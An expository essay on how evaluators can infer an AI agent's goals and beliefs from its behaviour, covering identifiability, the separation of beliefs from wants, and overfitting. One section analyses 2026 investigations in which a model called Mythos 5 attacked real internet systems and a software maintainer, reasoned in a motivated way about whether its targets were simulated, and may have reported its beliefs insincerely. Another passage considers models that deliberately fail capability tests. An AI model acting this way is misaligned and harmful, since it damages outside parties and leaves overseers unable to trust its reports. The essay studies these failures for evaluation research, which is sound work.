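An evaluator who has only seen an agent follow an optimal policy generally can't tell which of two worse policies the agent would prefer, because the rewards compatible with the optimal policy generally don't all rank the others the same way. Skalse and Abate prove that if the agent's policy is noisily rational instead, all the rewards compatible with it give the same ranking of policies in the environment where the evaluator observed the agent.

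Evaluators usually want to use tests to predict behaviour in other settings, where the predictions are much less accurate. In the review example, suppose the agent moves to a company where 90% of submissions pass. An agent that gets 10 either way still expects 10 from submitting, but one that gets 20 for passing now expects 18. If submitting untested code earned a certain 12, the two agents would choose differently, although nothing in their earlier behaviour distinguished them.

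Skalse and colleagues prove that if a change of environment alters the probabilities of what follows an action, then for any value, some reward that fits the old behaviour gives the action that value in the new environment. They note that this requires letting the reward vary with the outcome of a step. This worst-case result shows that some rewards that fit the test will badly mislead the evaluator after even a small change, but not that a sensible fitting method would pick one of them. They suggest combining data from several environments, as Amin and Singh did, because different kinds of data from one environment tend to leave the same ambiguities.

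### Wrong assumptions about the agent

So far we have assumed that the evaluator's behavioural model is correct. Skalse and Abate also analyse incorrect models, and find that some errors matter much more than others.

An error in β, which sets how noisy the evaluator assumes the agent to be, doesn't change how policies are ranked. If the evaluator assumes that the agent is noisier than it is, the inferred rewards come out too large, but all by the same factor. If the evaluator only wants to know which policy is best, the noise can also have a different form from the one assumed, as long as the agent takes the best action more often than any other. Skalse and Abate prove that if the evaluator instead assumes the agent is perfectly optimal, no departure from that assumption is guaranteed to be safe.

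Errors about discounting are more serious. In the maze, the agent's preference for y 4 steps away over x 11 steps away implied that y was worth at least 21% as much as x. If the evaluator had assumed a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.8, the same preference would have implied at least 48%.

A small mistake in the discount factor can also cause a large error, because the terms in potential shaping cancel only when the discount factor is exactly right. In the coding agent example, if Φ(start) = 0 and Φ(tested) = 1,000, the shaped reward is 900 for running tests and −990 for submitting the tested code. At γ = 0.9, that plan is still worth 900 − 891 = 9, so the shaped reward fits the behaviour as well as the original. At γ = 0.91, the plan is worth 900 − 900.9 = −0.9, so an agent with the shaped reward would submit its code untested for 5, while an agent with the original reward would still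 run the tests.

Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, or in the assumptions about how the environment works, can have large effects of this kind, however small the error is. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank every policy the same way. With either error, the evaluator has no guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one. A method that preferred small rewards would not choose contrived-looking numbers such as 900 and −990, but that preference would be another assumption about the agent, and the behaviour doesn't support it.

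Sampling error also makes goals harder to infer, mainly when an agent is almost indifferent between its options. Skalse and Abate prove that for any behavioural model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward, two nearly identical policies can come from opposite rewards. Their proof uses rewards close to zero. For example, an agent that slightly likes an option might choose it 51% of the time and one that slightly dislikes it 49%, and a hundred runs won't reliably distinguish them. Skalse and Abate expect such agents to be rare, so this result is less worrying than the one about discounting.

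The form of the discounting matters as well as the rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents that don't weight future rewards by γᵗ. Its main example is a form of hyperbolic discounting, which fits human behaviour better than exponential discounting does. A reward t steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + t). Suppose buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits that follow have a reward of 30. Before buying, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better than going home, which is worth 0. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

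An agent that doesn't foresee this change of mind will buy the membership and never exercise. An evaluator who assumes ordinary discounting and optimal choice would have to conclude that the agent likes owning memberships. Correcting these assumptions doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate show that, for agents with non-exponential discounting, behaviour generally contains too little information to identify which policy is best under the agent's own reward. Their definition of non-exponential discounting also covers an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores everything after that.

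### Separating a goal from the way an agent pursues it

All these results take the behavioural model as given, even if it is slightly wrong. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) consider an evaluator who has to infer this model together with the reward. They call the part of an agent that turns a reward into a policy its planner. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The evaluator sees only the policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward.

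Even an evaluator who knows the policy perfectly, and so can learn nothing from further observation, cannot rule out any reward. For every reward, there is some planner that turns it into the observed policy, since a planner can produce that policy whatever the reward is.

That planner is absurd, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help. They describe three absurd explanations that are nearly as simple as any explanation can be:

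| Planner | Reward | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 for anything else | It wants only to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 for anything else | It always does what it likes least |
| Ignores the reward and follows the observed policy | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |

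Simplicity is measured here by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. The simplest planner and reward that together reproduce the behaviour can be turned into a program for the policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. A few more short instructions turn the policy into any row of the table, so each row is at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation. This holds in any programming language that can express these few operations briefly, but it may not hold in a language invented to give the true explanation the shortest possible name.

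A similar argument applies to an explanation that people would find reasonable. If we reverse the sign of every reward in it and make the planner treat each reward as its negative, the two changes cancel. The policy stays the same, and the program grows by only a few instructions. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that competently pursues a goal from one that wants the opposite and systematically fails to get it.

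The shortcut model has the same symmetry. With w = 0.72, p = 0.8 and β = 2, it predicted the shortcut in 70% of runs. It predicts the same 70% for an agent that dislikes finishing the task and likes causing harm, but tends to choose whichever option it rates lower (β = −2). The evaluator had no evidence in the record against this second agent, and excluded it by assuming that β couldn't be negative.

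Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias, including how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating desires from mistakes.

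This part is a conjecture and is less convincing. An explanation can be very complex and still be the simplest one available. If people's behaviour comes from desires and a flawed planner, the shortest program for the behaviour might include both, and the absurd explanations would then be slightly longer. The same argument would also count against simplicity in physics, where one could put the whole history of the world into the initial conditions and use laws that explain nothing. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation is still almost exactly as simple as the reasonable one.

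Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't make simplicity enough to identify a system's goals either, because a planner that ignores rewards takes no longer to run than the policy itself.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Looking inside the agent might help identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob is unlikely to have the winning hand. Or she may have exactly the opposite goal in this hand, to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the tens.

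If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show whether she was trying to win or lose. A program trying to win would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. A program trying to lose would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. But this works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning actually represents that chance. A neural network has no such labels, so a researcher has to establish what its internal states represent before using them to identify a goal.

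Russell has questioned whether the theorem matters in practice. In 1997, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake.

Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but replied that he had tried to lose at chess himself, against his young daughter. He wanted to encourage her without making it obvious that he was losing on purpose, and sometimes he failed to lose. We interpret the two games differently because we know about the prize money, the audience and what parents want for their children. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for such background judgements about what agents are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. They argue that people must already share these assumptions to understand one another, because observation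 alone can't provide them.

This reply answers the objection, but it also makes the theorem less alarming, because evaluators need only assumptions they can state and defend, not certainty about every logically possible planner. Armstrong later suggested that language models could supply these assumptions because they are trained on so much human writing about motives. He gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a prompt in which Kasparov made a poor queen move. GPT-3 answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win when his opponent was Deep Blue, but probably cared more about encouraging his daughter when she was the opponent. Armstrong cautioned that such a model handles only descriptions, and that its words still have to refer to the right things in the world.

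Assumptions that work for people may not work for AI systems. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous abilities may lack them, or it may be failing on purpose, like Armstrong against his daughter. An evaluator can look for independent evidence of competence, for instance by checking whether the model solves equally hard problems when it has no apparent reason to fail. That evidence supports a positive β but doesn't prove it, since a sceptic could always claim that the model wanted to fail those problems too.

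## Separating what a system believes from what it wants

Alice's call at the poker table had two explanations, because a different belief can make up for a different goal. The shortcut model has the same ambiguity, because the goal weight w and the degree of belief p appear in it only as the product wp.

### An indifferent system and a mistaken one

If g, h and β are all 1 and the agent takes the shortcut in 70% of runs, the log-odds are 0.847, so 1 − w·p = 0.847 and w·p = 0.153. One system that fits this result is almost sure that the victim is real but hardly cares (p = 0.95, w = 0.16). Another cares a great deal about real victims but thinks there is only a 2% chance that this one is real (p = 0.02, w = 7.6). The table shows how often each system would take the shortcut in four tests.

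| Test | Indifferent system | Mistaken system |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 70% |
| Harm twice as large | 67% | 67% |
| Agent convinced that the victim is simulated | 73% | 73% |
| Agent convinced that the victim is real | 70% | 0.1% |

Repeating the original test measures the 70% more exactly, but this only narrows the estimate of the product w·p, not of w or p separately. A million runs would put w·p between about 0.148 and 0.157, and both systems would still fit. Doubling the harm doubles the product for both systems, and convincing the agent that the victim is simulated removes the harm term for both. Only the last test distinguishes them, because it raises p to 1, which makes the product equal to w.

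The evaluator can then solve for both numbers. If the rate falls to 50% once the agent is convinced, the log-odds are zero, so w = 1 and the original p must have been 0.153.

This calculation assumes that the agent fully believes what it reads. If the message raises p only to some unknown value, an evaluator can work out from the two rates how many times larger p became (6.5 times in this example) but not its starting value. The calculation also assumes that the message changes nothing except p. The message "The victim is real and off limits" states both a fact and a rule, so an evaluator who used it would mistake obedience to the rule for concern about victims.

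An agent that is indifferent to harm poses another difficulty, because it behaves almost the same way whatever it believes about the victim. Convincing it that the victim is real lowers its rate from 70.0% to 69.8%, and the evaluator would need several hundred thousand runs of each kind to detect the change. With a modest number of runs, the evaluator could tell that w is small but would learn almost nothing about p.

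The alternative is to measure the belief separately. The evaluator could ask the agent, or observe a choice that depends on whether the victim is real but not on concern for the victim. For example, the agent might allow for the victim's working hours when it expects a reply. If this gives p = 0.02, then w must be 7.6. Smolin and Wilder's method, which infers a degree of belief from a model's responses, could also be used. All of this assumes that the same belief governs the agent's answers and its actions.

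### When an outcome's value depends on the state of the world

Decision theorists knew about this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage showed that an observer can work out people's probabilities from their choices between bets, if those choices satisfy certain axioms. The method assumes that a prize is worth the same to the person whichever event wins it.

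In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage with a counterexample about a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Suppose the man thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but money would be worth twice as much to him if she lived. He would risk up to two dollars to win one by betting that she would survive. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to him either way would conclude that he put her chances at two in three.

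The expected utility of an option x is the sum of p(s)·u(x, s) over the possible states s. If we replace each probability p(s) with another positive probability q(s) and multiply the utilities in that state by p(s)/q(s), every product stays the same, and so does every choice. The exchange between w and p is a special case in which harm reduces utility only if the victim is real.

One remedy is to describe outcomes so fully that their value no longer depends on the state, for example as "a real person suffers harm". But the method then requires the agent's preferences about impossible combinations, such as harming a real person in a state where no real person exists.

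Aumann's point also weakens the test that separated the indifferent system from the mistaken one. In the shortcut model, the gain is assumed to be the same whether or not the victim is real. Without that assumption, a third system also fits the behaviour. It believes the victim is equally likely to be real or simulated, and values the shortcut at 1.96 if the victim is simulated and −0.27 if real. The average is 0.847, which again gives 70%. Once convinced that the victim is real, this system takes the shortcut in 43% of runs, while the mistaken system does so in 0.1%. The evaluator can tell them apart only by the size of the drop, which means trusting the assumed form of the noise. If both systems always chose the better option, both would stop taking the shortcut once convinced.

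Such a dependence is quite likely in practice. In a cybersecurity exercise, attacking someone uninvolved does not help the agent solve the exercise.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

An evaluator who knows what an agent wants may still be unable to predict its behaviour without knowing what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an agent that does whatever is best according to its internal model of cause and effect. They assume this model is right about the effects of the agent's decisions in the environment where people have observed the agent, but may be wrong about anything else.

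In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the observed data, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Among them, A works for everyone and B for half. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients on a second drug, which gives everyone that level of blood pressure. Which treatment will the system believe is better?

For the 40% who would have had that blood pressure anyway, the system must believe what the data show. A succeeds for all of them and B for half, so this group adds 0.2 to A's lead over B in the overall success rate. Nobody has seen the other 60% at this blood pressure, so the system could believe that A would cure all of them and B none, or the reverse. The overall lead it believes A has could therefore be anything from −0.4 to +0.8. Bellot and colleagues prove that such bounds are tight, meaning that for every value in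 the range, some world model fits everything observed. Because the range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

The same data don't determine what the system believes about harm. It could believe that giving A harms nobody, or that up to 40% of patients would do well on B but badly on A.

Bellot and colleagues also consider a system whose hidden goal is its own measure of health. If the observer knows only that this measure is good at least 90% of the time when the official one is, the range widens to between −0.64 and +0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the range runs from −1 to +1, the widest possible. It is equally wide if the observer knows the goal, and knows that something about the new environment has changed, but not how.

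These are worst-case results, and a system that has learned a lot of medicine would not hold some of the beliefs they allow about the unseen patients. Bellot and colleagues show that observing the agent in more environments narrows the range of possible beliefs, as do assumptions about which variables affect which. But if an evaluator has seen an agent behave well in a simulation and knows only that deployment will differ somehow, this theory does not guarantee anything about what the agent will do once deployed.

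### The investigations of Mythos 5

Two investigations in 2026 tried to change a system's beliefs using the approach that follows from the shortcut model. The first examined an incident in which a misconfiguration let Mythos 5 reach the real internet during a cybersecurity exercise. Mythos 5 published malicious software there, and 15 outside systems installed it. The second examined the attempted attack on a software maintainer in AISI's July test.

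Anthropic first explained the incident with the published software by what the model believed. On 30 July it reported that the model seemed to have attacked real targets because it took them for part of a simulation, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated this explanation. If it was right, p in the shortcut model was close to zero. Anthropic withdrew the claim in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The evidence had been the model's written reasoning, in which it regularly called the internet a simulation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed" (Claude is Anthropic's family of models).

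For the September assessment, Anthropic used resampling: re-running an AI system from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing what it sees. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the investigators added signs that its target was real. The share of samples in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted against outside systems stayed near 45%. Adding signs that the target was fake made no clear difference to its actions either.

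The investigators then added one line stating clearly that the target was on the public internet and was not a replica. With that line, the model never published the software by its original route, but in 22% of samples it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Anthropic also tested whether the model could recognise the evidence. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident on its own, and they classified 79% of the outputs as probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had treated only about 1% of the outputs that way. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and did not address whether the rest came from a real system.

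The comparison isn't quite fair to the model, because the copies had to answer the question while the original could ignore it. The original had also read in its instructions that it had no internet access, which is a legitimate reason to doubt any one sign that the system was real. But that doubt should shrink as signs accumulate. If each sign is twice as likely in a real system as in a simulated one, and the signs are independent, ten of them raise the probability that the system is real from 1% to about 91%. The signs aren't fully independent, since a good simulation would produce many of them together, but the model saw hundreds.

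Anthropic interrupted the transcript at different points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and the answers depended on more than the evidence. Nearly nine in ten answers acknowledged this possibility soon after the model committed to its plan, but almost none did by the time it published the software. Acknowledgements also rose from 13% to 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read.

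In the AISI experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's summary of its work to state, for instance, that the attack would affect real people and that nothing in the exercise used the maintainer's software. They ran 25 samples at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to 16, and let each sample continue for up to 50 turns. With 16 edits, Mythos 5 kept attacking in all 25 samples. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25.

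### Testing the explanations

Indifference to harm (w close to zero) explains why the action rate stayed near 45% when the model wrote much more often that the target might be real, but not why the rate then fell to zero. The line that stopped the model stated a fact and gave no instruction, so an indifferent agent would have had no reason to stop or to look for a simulated route instead. Indifference also fits the AISI result less well than it first seems to. If the model had accepted that nothing in the exercise used the maintainer's software, the attack would have been pointless, and an agent that cared only about the task would have dropped it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model instead wrote more and more often, as the attack went on, that attacking the maintainer helped with its task.

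The model's reports may have been insincere, so that it acted on a higher p than it admitted. The private-note effect supports this, and so do the model's responses to being challenged. Whenever it conceded some chance of real harm, Anthropic's investigators asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the concession and said that everything was certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. The investigators also used a tool that describes a network's internal activity in sentences. At 44 of the 234 steps where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. But these descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic calls the evidence weak and found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

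Insincerity is also an incomplete explanation. If the model secretly had a high p and attacked anyway, w must have been low, and the difficulties with indifference return. In the AISI experiment, the model said when asked that the attack would harm a real person. To explain both results by insincerity, we would have to suppose that it hid its knowledge of the harm from Anthropic's questioners and exaggerated that knowledge to AISI's.

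Perhaps the model ignored the possibility of a real victim until its belief passed some threshold. This fits Anthropic's numbers, since signs that the target was real had no effect, while a flat statement that it was real had a large one. But a fixed w with no threshold fits them about as well. The 88% is the share of samples that mentioned that the target might be real, not the probability the model assigned to that. In one exchange, the model put that probability at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% when challenged. Suppose the signs raised p from 1% to 5% and the flat statement raised it to nearly 100%. With w = 5, and β and h still 1, an action rate that started at 45% would fall only to 40% and then to below 1%. A model that cared about victims but was badly mistaken about whether the target was real could therefore have produced Anthropic's results. Evidence that raised p to perhaps 30% or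 60% would help distinguish a threshold from a steady effect.

The AISI results are harder to reconcile with a caring but mistaken agent, because those edits included plain statements about real people. But Anthropic measured how often the model acted within five turns, while AISI allowed up to 50. If the chance of acting is the same at every turn, 45% over five turns means about 11% per turn, which becomes more than 99% over 50. If the edits had halved the chance per turn, the model would still have attacked in about 95% of runs, and 25 attacks in 25 runs would have been unsurprising. The comparison is rough, since the scenarios differ and Järviniemi and colleagues also counted preparations as attacks. Still, AISI's flat curve doesn't rule out a considerable effect on each decision.

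The shortcut model also has no term for momentum, the tendency to continue because one has already started. Anthropic found evidence of momentum when it reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic saw the same pattern in two other incidents involving different models.

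Adding momentum to the shortcut model is easy:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β(g − w·p·h) + m·k

Here k is the number of recent turns the agent has spent on the attack, and m is how much each one adds to the log-odds of continuing. An evaluator who leaves this term out will attribute its effect to something else, most likely a low w. This mistake is easy to make with the AISI experiment, because the investigators restarted the model when its attack was already under way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 full runs of AISI's test, but continued every time it was restarted in the middle of the attack. Part of that difference is selection, since the investigators chose a run in which the model had already found someone to attack. Momentum probably matters less in Anthropic's experiment with signs of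 reality, which restarted the model before it had committed to its plan.

I think momentum is the most useful addition to the model, but the reminder experiment doesn't establish it. The AI system may give less weight to text further back, regardless of what it has done since. Replacing the intervening turns with unrelated work would test this. The reminder was also an instruction, so the experiment shows only how quickly a rule loses its effect. Placing the unambiguous line about the public internet one, two and three turns earlier would show whether a belief fades too.

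Other models in Anthropic's assessment responded differently. An internal research model broke into outside systems and stopped when it recognised a real company. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and never when the investigators replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. When they added a sentence to its reasoning that said the environment was real, it stopped every time. A low p and a substantial w would explain this fairly well, though a sentence that the model takes for its own conclusion may affect its behaviour in ways other than changing its beliefs.

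Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its behaviour depended on whether it believed it had permission, so an evaluator who had varied only the evidence that the company was real might have wrongly concluded that the model was indifferent to attacking a real company.

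### Where Anthropic and AISI disagree

Both investigations conclude that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and also describes the model as reckless, meaning willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Järviniemi and colleagues call it motivated reasoning. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

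Anthropic and Järviniemi and colleagues offer different explanations for the gap between what the model said and what it did. Anthropic suspects, on weak evidence, that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have carried over well to direct questions but badly to long, difficult tasks. On that account, there may be no single hidden p for the evaluator to find, because the model has one disposition when it answers questions and another when it works. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap in five other models when they asked whether the attack would harm real people. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5, so the measured belief depends partly on the question.

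Järviniemi and colleagues also disagree with Anthropic about the role of training. They hypothesise that training favoured models whose conclusions help them finish tasks, whether or not the evidence supports those conclusions, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which had access, found biased reasoning in transcripts from training, but its rate did not rise during training. The company takes this to suggest that its training tasks did not directly reward the habit. However, the rate would also have stayed constant if an earlier stage of training had produced the habit and this stage had merely failed to remove it.

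Newer models behaved better in both sets of tests. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final step in 60% of samples, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic credits changes in training, and reports that adding more safety training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the newer models also recognise much more often that their conduct is being tested, and that they can't tell which change caused the improvement. This is the w·p problem with a different belief, since a model may behave well because it cares more about victims or because it thinks it is being tested.

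The practical disagreement is about how to judge models that misbehave after saying that everything is simulated. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly saying this, so the company is cautious about what the results imply for real settings. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure anyway. Their advice seems better for safety decisions, because Mythos 5 also said that its targets were simulated when they were real. But such behaviour doesn't help to estimate w, since an agent that cares about real people could attack a target it correctly believes is simulated.

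## When a model fits because it could fit anything

When an explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour doesn't fit, an evaluator can usually make it fit by adding something to the model, such as a threshold or a term for momentum. Some of these additions may be right. But with enough of them, the model would have fitted whatever Mythos 5 did, so a good fit is no evidence that Mythos 5 has the goals and beliefs in the model.

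Overfitting is separate from the trade-off between w and p, which leaves the shortcut model's predictions accurate, and it can occur even when every parameter is identifiable. In the earlier example of 100 scenarios run once each, suppose the agent's true shortcut rate is 70% in every scenario and the evaluator fits a separate rate for each. Each rate is structurally identifiable, because enough runs of a scenario would determine it. But after one run the best-fitting rate is either 0% or 100%, so the model predicts that a second run will end as the first did. That prediction is right in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, while always predicting the shortcut would be right in 70%.

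### One number can store a whole record

Smolin and Wilder warn that one latent number could encode any behaviour. For example, if 1 stands for a shortcut and 0 for obedience, sixteen runs might give the record 1011011101101101. Putting "0." in front turns this record into a binary fraction, which is about 0.716507 in decimal. Doubling that number gives 1.433, and the digit before the decimal point is the first outcome, 1. Doubling the remaining fraction, 0.433, gives 0.866, so the second outcome is 0. Repeating these steps recovers the other fourteen outcomes. This model has one parameter and fits perfectly, but it could have fitted any of the 65,536 possible records just as well.

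The doubling rule looks contrived, but a smooth formula can do the same job. Mother Jones' *How to Draw an Elephant Using Trigonometry* (2018) describes an equation by Steven Piantadosi, from his paper "One parameter is always enough", that fits any scatter plot if its single parameter is precise enough. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a version of it:

y = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

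Here x is the position of a data point in the list, τ is the number of binary digits stored for each point, and α is the only parameter fitted to the data. With suitable values of α, Boué drew several animals and reproduced a recording of a man saying "Hello world".

To fit a thousand data points with eight binary digits each, α must be specified to about 2,400 decimal digits. Boué also fitted 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index, using an α with about 230 digits. The formula matched all 95 values but produced random ones for later days, because α contained no information about them.

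An evaluator who reports a degree of belief to two decimal places can encode little data in it, because 101 possible values can store fewer than seven yes-or-no answers. Milder versions of the problem are more likely in practice. Francis and Transtrum (2019) describe models that can fit far more than their parameter counts suggest. One symptom is that the fit has many local optima, so searches from different starting points may end at very different parameter values.

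### Any behaviour maximises something

Goals can be just as flexible. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) points out that any policy is optimal under some cost function if nothing restricts that function, and that finding such a function need not explain the behaviour. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent actually does. Saying that an agent maximises a utility function therefore rules out no behaviour until we restrict what the function may depend on.

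Economists usually assume that utility depends only on the amounts of goods a person gets, and that more is better. Suppose an agent has 84 credits to spend each day on running tests and reading pages of documentation. On Monday a test costs 3 credits and a page costs 4, and the agent buys 4 tests and 18 pages. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys 18 tests and 4 pages. On each day, the other day's purchase would have cost only 70 credits, so the agent could have bought it and had 14 credits left. No utility function that meets the economists' assumptions can explain both choices, but one that also depends on the day of the week can.

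Crawford and Tian (2026) restate the general result, Afriat's theorem, in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*. A well-behaved utility function can explain a set of purchases if and only if they contain no contradiction like this one, even one that involves three or more purchases. Economists call this condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

### When a good fit is persuasive

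A restriction helps only if behaviour could plausibly have violated it. The psychologists Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a good fit does not show three things a reader needs to know: which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and how likely they were in the first place.

All three matter for the shortcut model. Suppose it fits shortcut rates of 88%, 70% and 42% at harm sizes of 0, 1 and 2. The first two rates determine the line, which leaves only one possible value for the third, so the model could have failed. But if the evaluator made only ten runs at each harm size, a true rate of 42% would produce between one and seven shortcuts about 98% of the time, and the data would rule out very little. And if every rival theory also predicts that agents take fewer shortcuts when the harm is larger, the fit gives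 no reason to prefer the shortcut model.

Critics replied that some lasting theories, including Kepler's, at first had only a good fit to support them. Roberts and Pashler answered in their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* that Kepler's case supports their own view, because it was clear which observations would have contradicted his theory.

### How often random choices would pass

To check whether a consistency test could have failed, economists calculate how often random choices would pass it. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the idea to work by Becker in 1962 and Bronars in 1987. In the example with credits, the agent could buy up to 28 tests on Monday and up to 28 pages on Tuesday. Its choices contradict each other only if it buys fewer than 12 tests on Monday and fewer than 12 pages on Tuesday. An agent that picked a random point on each budget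 would do both with probability (12/28)² = 9/49, or 18%, so it would pass the test 82% of the time without having any preferences.

Crawford and Tian get the same 82% in an illustration with two goods, and 95% when they add a third. They prove that for a fixed number of purchases, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, as long as relative prices keep varying. A contradiction can arise only when spending favours particular goods, and most ways of dividing a budget among many goods spread it thinly. So if an AI agent divides its effort among hundreds of activities, the fact that it never contradicts itself is very weak evidence that it has stable goals.

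The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a score that accounts for this. It is the share of observed behaviour that passes minus the share of possible behaviour that would pass. An agent that always passes would score 0.18 with the two goods above and 0.05 with three.

Fuller tests and stricter theories can make it harder for random choices to fit. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), an experiment on whether people consider related decisions together or one at a time, found that random choices would pass one of the individual tests 43% of the time, but the full tests at most 0.06% of the time. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) found that simulated random choices passed GARP in 23% to 68% of cases, depending on how the researchers generated them. The same choices almost always violated subjective expected utility, a stricter theory that also requires consistent probabilities.

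*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applied this check to an early language model. It took an index of consistency, which equals 1 when choices contain no contradictions, and subtracted from it the same index for simulated random choices. GPT's average margin was 0.279 for choices about risk, compared with 0.262 for people, and its margin was also slightly higher for choices about time, other people and food. Since the index can't exceed 1, random choices must have averaged about 0.72 or less, so the test was not trivially easy.

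But passing such a test doesn't show that a model weighs its options. An agent that splits its budget equally between two goods, without comparing them, never violates GARP, because that split maximizes a standard utility function at any prices.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

GARP gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas a fitted model usually misses the data by some amount. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a theory's prediction error with the smallest error anyone could achieve, since some behaviour is noisy and no theory could predict it perfectly. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, combine this with a measure of what the theory excludes:

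completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − smallest possible error)

restrictiveness = average, over made-up data sets, of (model's distance from the data / naive model's distance from the data)

The naive model is a simple benchmark that any serious theory should beat. A completeness of 1 means the theory predicts as well as possible, and a restrictiveness near 0 means it can fit almost anything.

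They applied both measures to a version of cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities and value money. For each of 25 lotteries, the data recorded the guaranteed amount that people considered equally good. The naive model, which values a lottery at its average payout, had an error of 98.32. Prospect theory's error was 63.75, and the best achievable error was 61.87. Prospect theory's completeness was (98.32 − 63.75) / (98.32 − 61.87) = 0.95.

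This fit is less impressive given that the theory's restrictiveness was only 0.29. With just three parameters, the theory also achieved an average of 71% of the possible improvement on randomly generated answers that met only basic conditions, such as valuing a better lottery more. Removing the parameter for how people value money lowered completeness only to 0.91 and raised restrictiveness to 0.49. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that the parameters for distorting probabilities are the more useful ones.

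The same calculation shows how much the shortcut model depends on assuming β can't be negative. The naive model here predicts 50% everywhere, and distance is the sum of squared differences. Each entry in the last two columns is the shortcut model's distance divided by the naive model's.

| Made-up shortcut rates at h = 0, 1, 2 | β zero or positive | β of either sign |
|---|---|---|
| 88%, 70%, 42% | 0 | 0 |
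| 42%, 70%, 88% | 0.56 | 0 |
| 80%, 20%, 80% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Average (restrictiveness) | 0.48 | 0.30 |

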